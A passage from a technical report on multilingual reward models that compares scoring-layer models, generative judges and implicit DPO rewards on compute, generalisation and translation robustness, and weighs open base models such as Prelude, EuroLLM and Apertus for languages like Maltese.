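Compute per judgement differs more than accuracy. Suppose an 8B judge reads 500 tokens of instructions and a 500-token answer, then writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. It processes four times as many tokens as a scoring-layer model, so the job in the first table would take 28 GPU-hours instead of 7. Writing is also slower than reading, because the model produces one token at a time. If it wrote at a quarter of its reading speed, the total would be about 71 GPU-hours, more than a 70B model with a scoring layer would need.

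A judge that only compares pairs also needs 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 judgements per prompt to compare 64 answers with one another, or about 40 million for 20,000 prompts. A knockout tournament needs only 63 per prompt, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer.

The main advantage of a generative judge is that it explains its verdicts. A Maltese speaker can read its explanation for rejecting an answer and notice that it misunderstood a word, which a score of −1.3 would not show. The explanation may not be the real reason for the verdict, and a good explanation can accompany a bad verdict. To find such misunderstandings, it would be enough to run the judge on a sample.

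A scoring layer is better suited to reinforcement learning because it is faster and its scores can take any value. If a judge gives 64 answers whole-number grades from 1 to 5, at least 13 of them must share a grade. When all the answers to a prompt receive a 4, an algorithm that compares each grade with their average learns nothing from that prompt. A developer can reduce this problem by averaging the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge gives a 70% probability to 4 and 30% to 5, the reward becomes 4.3. But a judge that reasons before grading may put nearly all the probability on one grade, which leaves the average close to a whole number.

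The evidence supports using a model with a scoring layer to score millions of answers. A generative judge is more useful for difficult cases and for checking the scoring model's choices, if the two do not share all the same weaknesses.

### Why implicit reward models generalise worse

An implicit reward model seems to avoid the choice between these two designs. A developer who has trained a language model on preferences with DPO can use its probabilities as scores, without adding a scoring layer or generating any text:

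r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π_ref(y | x) is the probability before training, and β is a positive constant. An answer scores highly if training made it more likely.

Earlier studies had found that implicit reward models often generalise worse than those with a scoring layer. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by training both kinds from the same language models with the same data and loss.

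One popular explanation was that an implicit model has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the problem of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Their implicit model recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time but produced none, so recognising answers evidently does not require being able to write them.

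They concluded that implicit models depend too much on the exact words. Consider first a model with a scoring layer, and assume for simplicity that training changes only that layer. One training step on a preference pair changes the score of some other answer by

change = η × g × h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

where η sets the size of the step, g is the probability the model gave to the wrong ranking, and each h is a hidden state. The dot product is large when the new answer's hidden state resembles that of the chosen answer more than that of the rejected one. Hidden states largely represent meaning, so the score of an answer with the same meaning tends to rise even if it uses different words.

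In an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the answers share. Making "Yes" more likely at the start of an answer makes alternatives such as "Sure" less likely, so the score of an equally good answer can fall because it is worded differently.

Researchers trained scoring-layer and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agree with a statement. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. When the answers were reworded without changing their meaning, the scoring-layer models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly.

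The effect was smaller with realistic data. The next table gives average pairwise accuracy for reward models built on six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Scoring layer | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
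| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The second row matters most for a multilingual reward model, because translation changes nearly all the words while keeping the meaning. Models with a scoring layer did better than implicit models on this test, but they still lost almost 9 points. Gureja and colleagues reported in 2024 that the two kinds lost about the same accuracy on translated pairs, so a scoring layer does not guarantee good transfer between languages. Implicit models were 10 points better when the test moved from chat to mathematics and code, which the theory does not fully explain.

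Scoring-layer models also give the two answers in a pair scores that are further apart, relative to the overall spread of the model's scores. Razin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a wider gap helps reinforcement learning, since a language model learns slowly when all its answers score about the same.

They found much the same advantages in a simple generative judge that answers whether a response is good. The reward is the probability it assigns to the word "Yes". This gives a continuous score without written reasoning, so it needs little more compute than a scoring layer.

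### Candidate base models

A scoring layer can only use what the base model represents, so the base model must be competent in the languages being judged. The reward model also inherits some of the base model's values, and the base model's licence limits how developers can release it. The table lists four candidates with all or much of their training data open, and two open-weight model families.

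| Base model | Sizes | Languages | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss public institutions, 2025) | 8B, 70B | Over 1,000 | Published | Apache 2.0 |
| EuroLLM (2024–2026) | 1.7B, 9B, 22B | 35 | Partly published | Apache 2.0 |
| OLMo 3 (Ai2, 2025) | 7B, 32B | Mainly English | Published | Apache 2.0 |
| Prelude (OpenEuroLLM, 2026) | 9B | 35 or 36 | Published except for the final phase | Apache 2.0 |
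| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | 0.6B to 32B, and larger mixture-of-experts models | 119 languages and dialects | Withheld | Apache 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 (Google, 2025) | 4B, 12B, 27B | Over 140 | Withheld | Google's own terms |

OLMo 3 is among the most open of these, but its focus on English makes it a poor choice for Maltese. Apertus covers far more languages than the others, and about 40% of its training text is not in English. EuroLLM and Prelude concentrate on Europe.

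Prelude is the newest. OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded consortium, announced it on 2 December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026). According to the announcement, OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the model was trained on about 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages. English, mathematics and code make up 80% of the data, which leaves roughly two trillion tokens for the other languages. Equal shares would give each of them about 60 billion, but small languages surely have less. The project page, also titled *Prelude 9B*, gives the number of languages as 36, including all official EU languages.

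The consortium designed Prelude's tokeniser for European languages, which should reduce the compute needed to score text in the smaller ones. It also released intermediate versions, code and training logs. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Prelude 9B* that the model card comes with the training data summary the EU's AI Act requires, and considers this useful for companies that must check where their data came from.

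OpenEuroLLM has yet to publish the data for the last training phase, where developers often use their best material, so outsiders cannot yet check everything that shaped the finished model. But it has published the version from just before that phase, together with its data. A project that needs a fully traceable base model could start from that version now, though the quality would probably be somewhat lower.

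Prelude also cannot yet follow instructions, although OpenEuroLLM plans to release a version within weeks that can. A reward model with a scoring layer doesn't have to hold a conversation, but Skywork started from instruction-trained models when it used Llama, and a generative judge would certainly need instruction training. Another drawback is that Prelude's training data includes machine-translated text, which could make a reward model built on it more tolerant of translationese, though nobody seems to have tested this.

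### Openness against capability

The strongest multilingual results so far come from models whose developers withhold the training data. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and DIBJudge, which builds on Qwen3 8B, both score about 91% on M-REWARDBENCH. Preferred Networks has done well in one language with its own base model, though that model is much larger than Prelude.

OpenEuroLLM reports that Prelude is consistently among the strongest of the open models it evaluated on multilingual tests. It describes Prelude's English performance as broadly competitive with that of other fully open models of similar size. That comparison leaves out Qwen and Gemma, and none of these tests measures how well a model judges answers.

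Nobody can therefore say exactly how much accuracy a reward model would lose by using a fully open base model, but results with other base models suggest that a loss of several points would not be surprising. With identical training data, Qwen3 14B beat Qwen2.5 14B by 3.8 points on M-REWARDBENCH, and Llama 3.1 8B beat Qwen3 8B by 6.5 points on Skywork's English benchmarks. The loss might be smaller in Maltese or Irish if the European models were trained on more good text in those languages, but that is speculation.

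A project could measure how far the open models are behind by training a reward model from each of Apertus 8B, EuroLLM 9B, Prelude and Qwen3 8B, then comparing the results with native speakers' rankings in a few languages. Skywork's public set of 80,000 pairs has about 80 million tokens if each answer averages 500. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one pass at 8B would take under three GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier. Even if the real figure were several times higher, a university could train all four for a few hundred dollars.

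The most accurate of the four might not be the best for every purpose. Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked best when the reward model and the language model being trained had the same origin. For reinforcement learning, EuroLLM's developers might therefore do better with a reward model built on EuroLLM, even if it ranked answers slightly less accurately than one built on Qwen. For best-of-n selection, accuracy in each language would be a better guide than shared origin.
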